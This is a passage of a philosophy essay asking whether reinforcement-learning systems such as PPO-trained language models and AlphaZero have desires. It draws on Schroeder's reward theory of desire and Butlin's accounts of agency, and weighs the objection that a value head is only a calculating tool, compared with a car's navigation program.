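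Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) ties desire to learning rather than to action. Schroeder holds that to want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, meaning that representing it as having happened contributes to a signal that drives learning. He bases this partly on research into dopamine. In his view, action and pleasure are normal effects of desire but not what it consists of, so a creature that could never act might still have desires.

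By this standard, PPO's value head is closer to desire during training than AlphaZero's is in a match. PPO subtracts the predicted value from the outcome that followed, and the difference drives learning. AlphaZero computes no such signal in a match, and neither does the language model once PPO training ends and developers delete the value head.

Even during training, the value head fits Schroeder's theory only loosely. It predicts reward, while the theory is about what counts as a reward. In language-model training, a separate checker or reward model usually determines that, so it isn't clear that the policy itself treats anything as a reward.

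Another objection to the theory is that a person would presumably still want lunch if a drug stopped them from learning for an hour. Schroeder's view can allow for this if the brain still produces the signal and the drug only blocks its effects. That reply doesn't extend to a frozen system such as AlphaZero in a match, because it produces no such signal.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Patrick Butlin (2022) asks which machine-learning systems are agents. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria, which systems meet if they learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. Systems trained by supervised learning, which copies labelled examples, meet these criteria as easily as those trained by reinforcement learning. Butlin argues that only systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, because this kind of learning is also sensitive to an output's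 instrumental value, meaning how useful it is for getting something else. A PPO-trained model can meet this further condition after its value head is removed, but a PRM trained on labelled solutions doesn't meet it on its own.

Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learning systems that search forward with a model of their environment can reasonably be said to act for reasons. AlphaZero qualifies because it works out where its moves lead. A basic Q-learning program uses value estimates to choose every action, but it has no such model and doesn't look ahead. By this standard, a system must use its estimates to compare predicted consequences, so using them at decision time isn't enough on its own.

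### Could a search evaluator be only a calculating tool?

A car's navigation program estimates the time left on each possible route and picks the quickest. If someone alters an estimate while the program is running, it picks another route. The program passes the alteration test, yet hardly anyone would say it wants to arrive. AlphaZero's value head may be the same kind of device with a better estimate. On this view, the search is a calculation, and only the person using it wants to win.

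One reply is that AlphaZero learned its values from the results of its own moves, while programmers wrote the navigation program's rules. Butlin's 2022 argument relies on this sort of difference. But if an engineer copied AlphaZero's final weights into a new computer that had never played a game, the copy would play exactly as AlphaZero does. If AlphaZero wants to win and the copy doesn't, then wanting makes no difference to what a system can do now, which would be an odd result for a theory of motivation.

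Another reply is based on planning. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. AlphaZero's search does this for thousands of moves it never plays. The navigation program does it in a simpler way when it compares roads the driver won't take. Under this proposal, both may be agents in a minimal sense, but that doesn't show that either wants anything.

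The objection may also apply to the value head but not to the whole program. A monkey can want juice even though no single neuron in its orbitofrontal cortex does, and a chess program could likewise have motivation even if its value head only calculates. This removes one argument against machine motivation but does not provide one in favour of it.

The objector can also point out that an animal that fails to find food gets weaker and may die, while AlphaZero is in the same condition after a loss as after a win. A battery-powered robot that keeps learning and works harder when its charge is low would partly answer this objection, since failure would stop it from acting. Anyone who still called the robot a calculator would have to say what wanting requires beyond the four marks. If their answer is feeling, neither the alteration test nor any of the comparisons above can detect it.

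The objection is weaker against a comparative claim. A value estimate that changes what a system does is more like motivation than one that doesn't, even in a navigation program. But if a navigation program can have such an estimate, having one is weak evidence of wanting.
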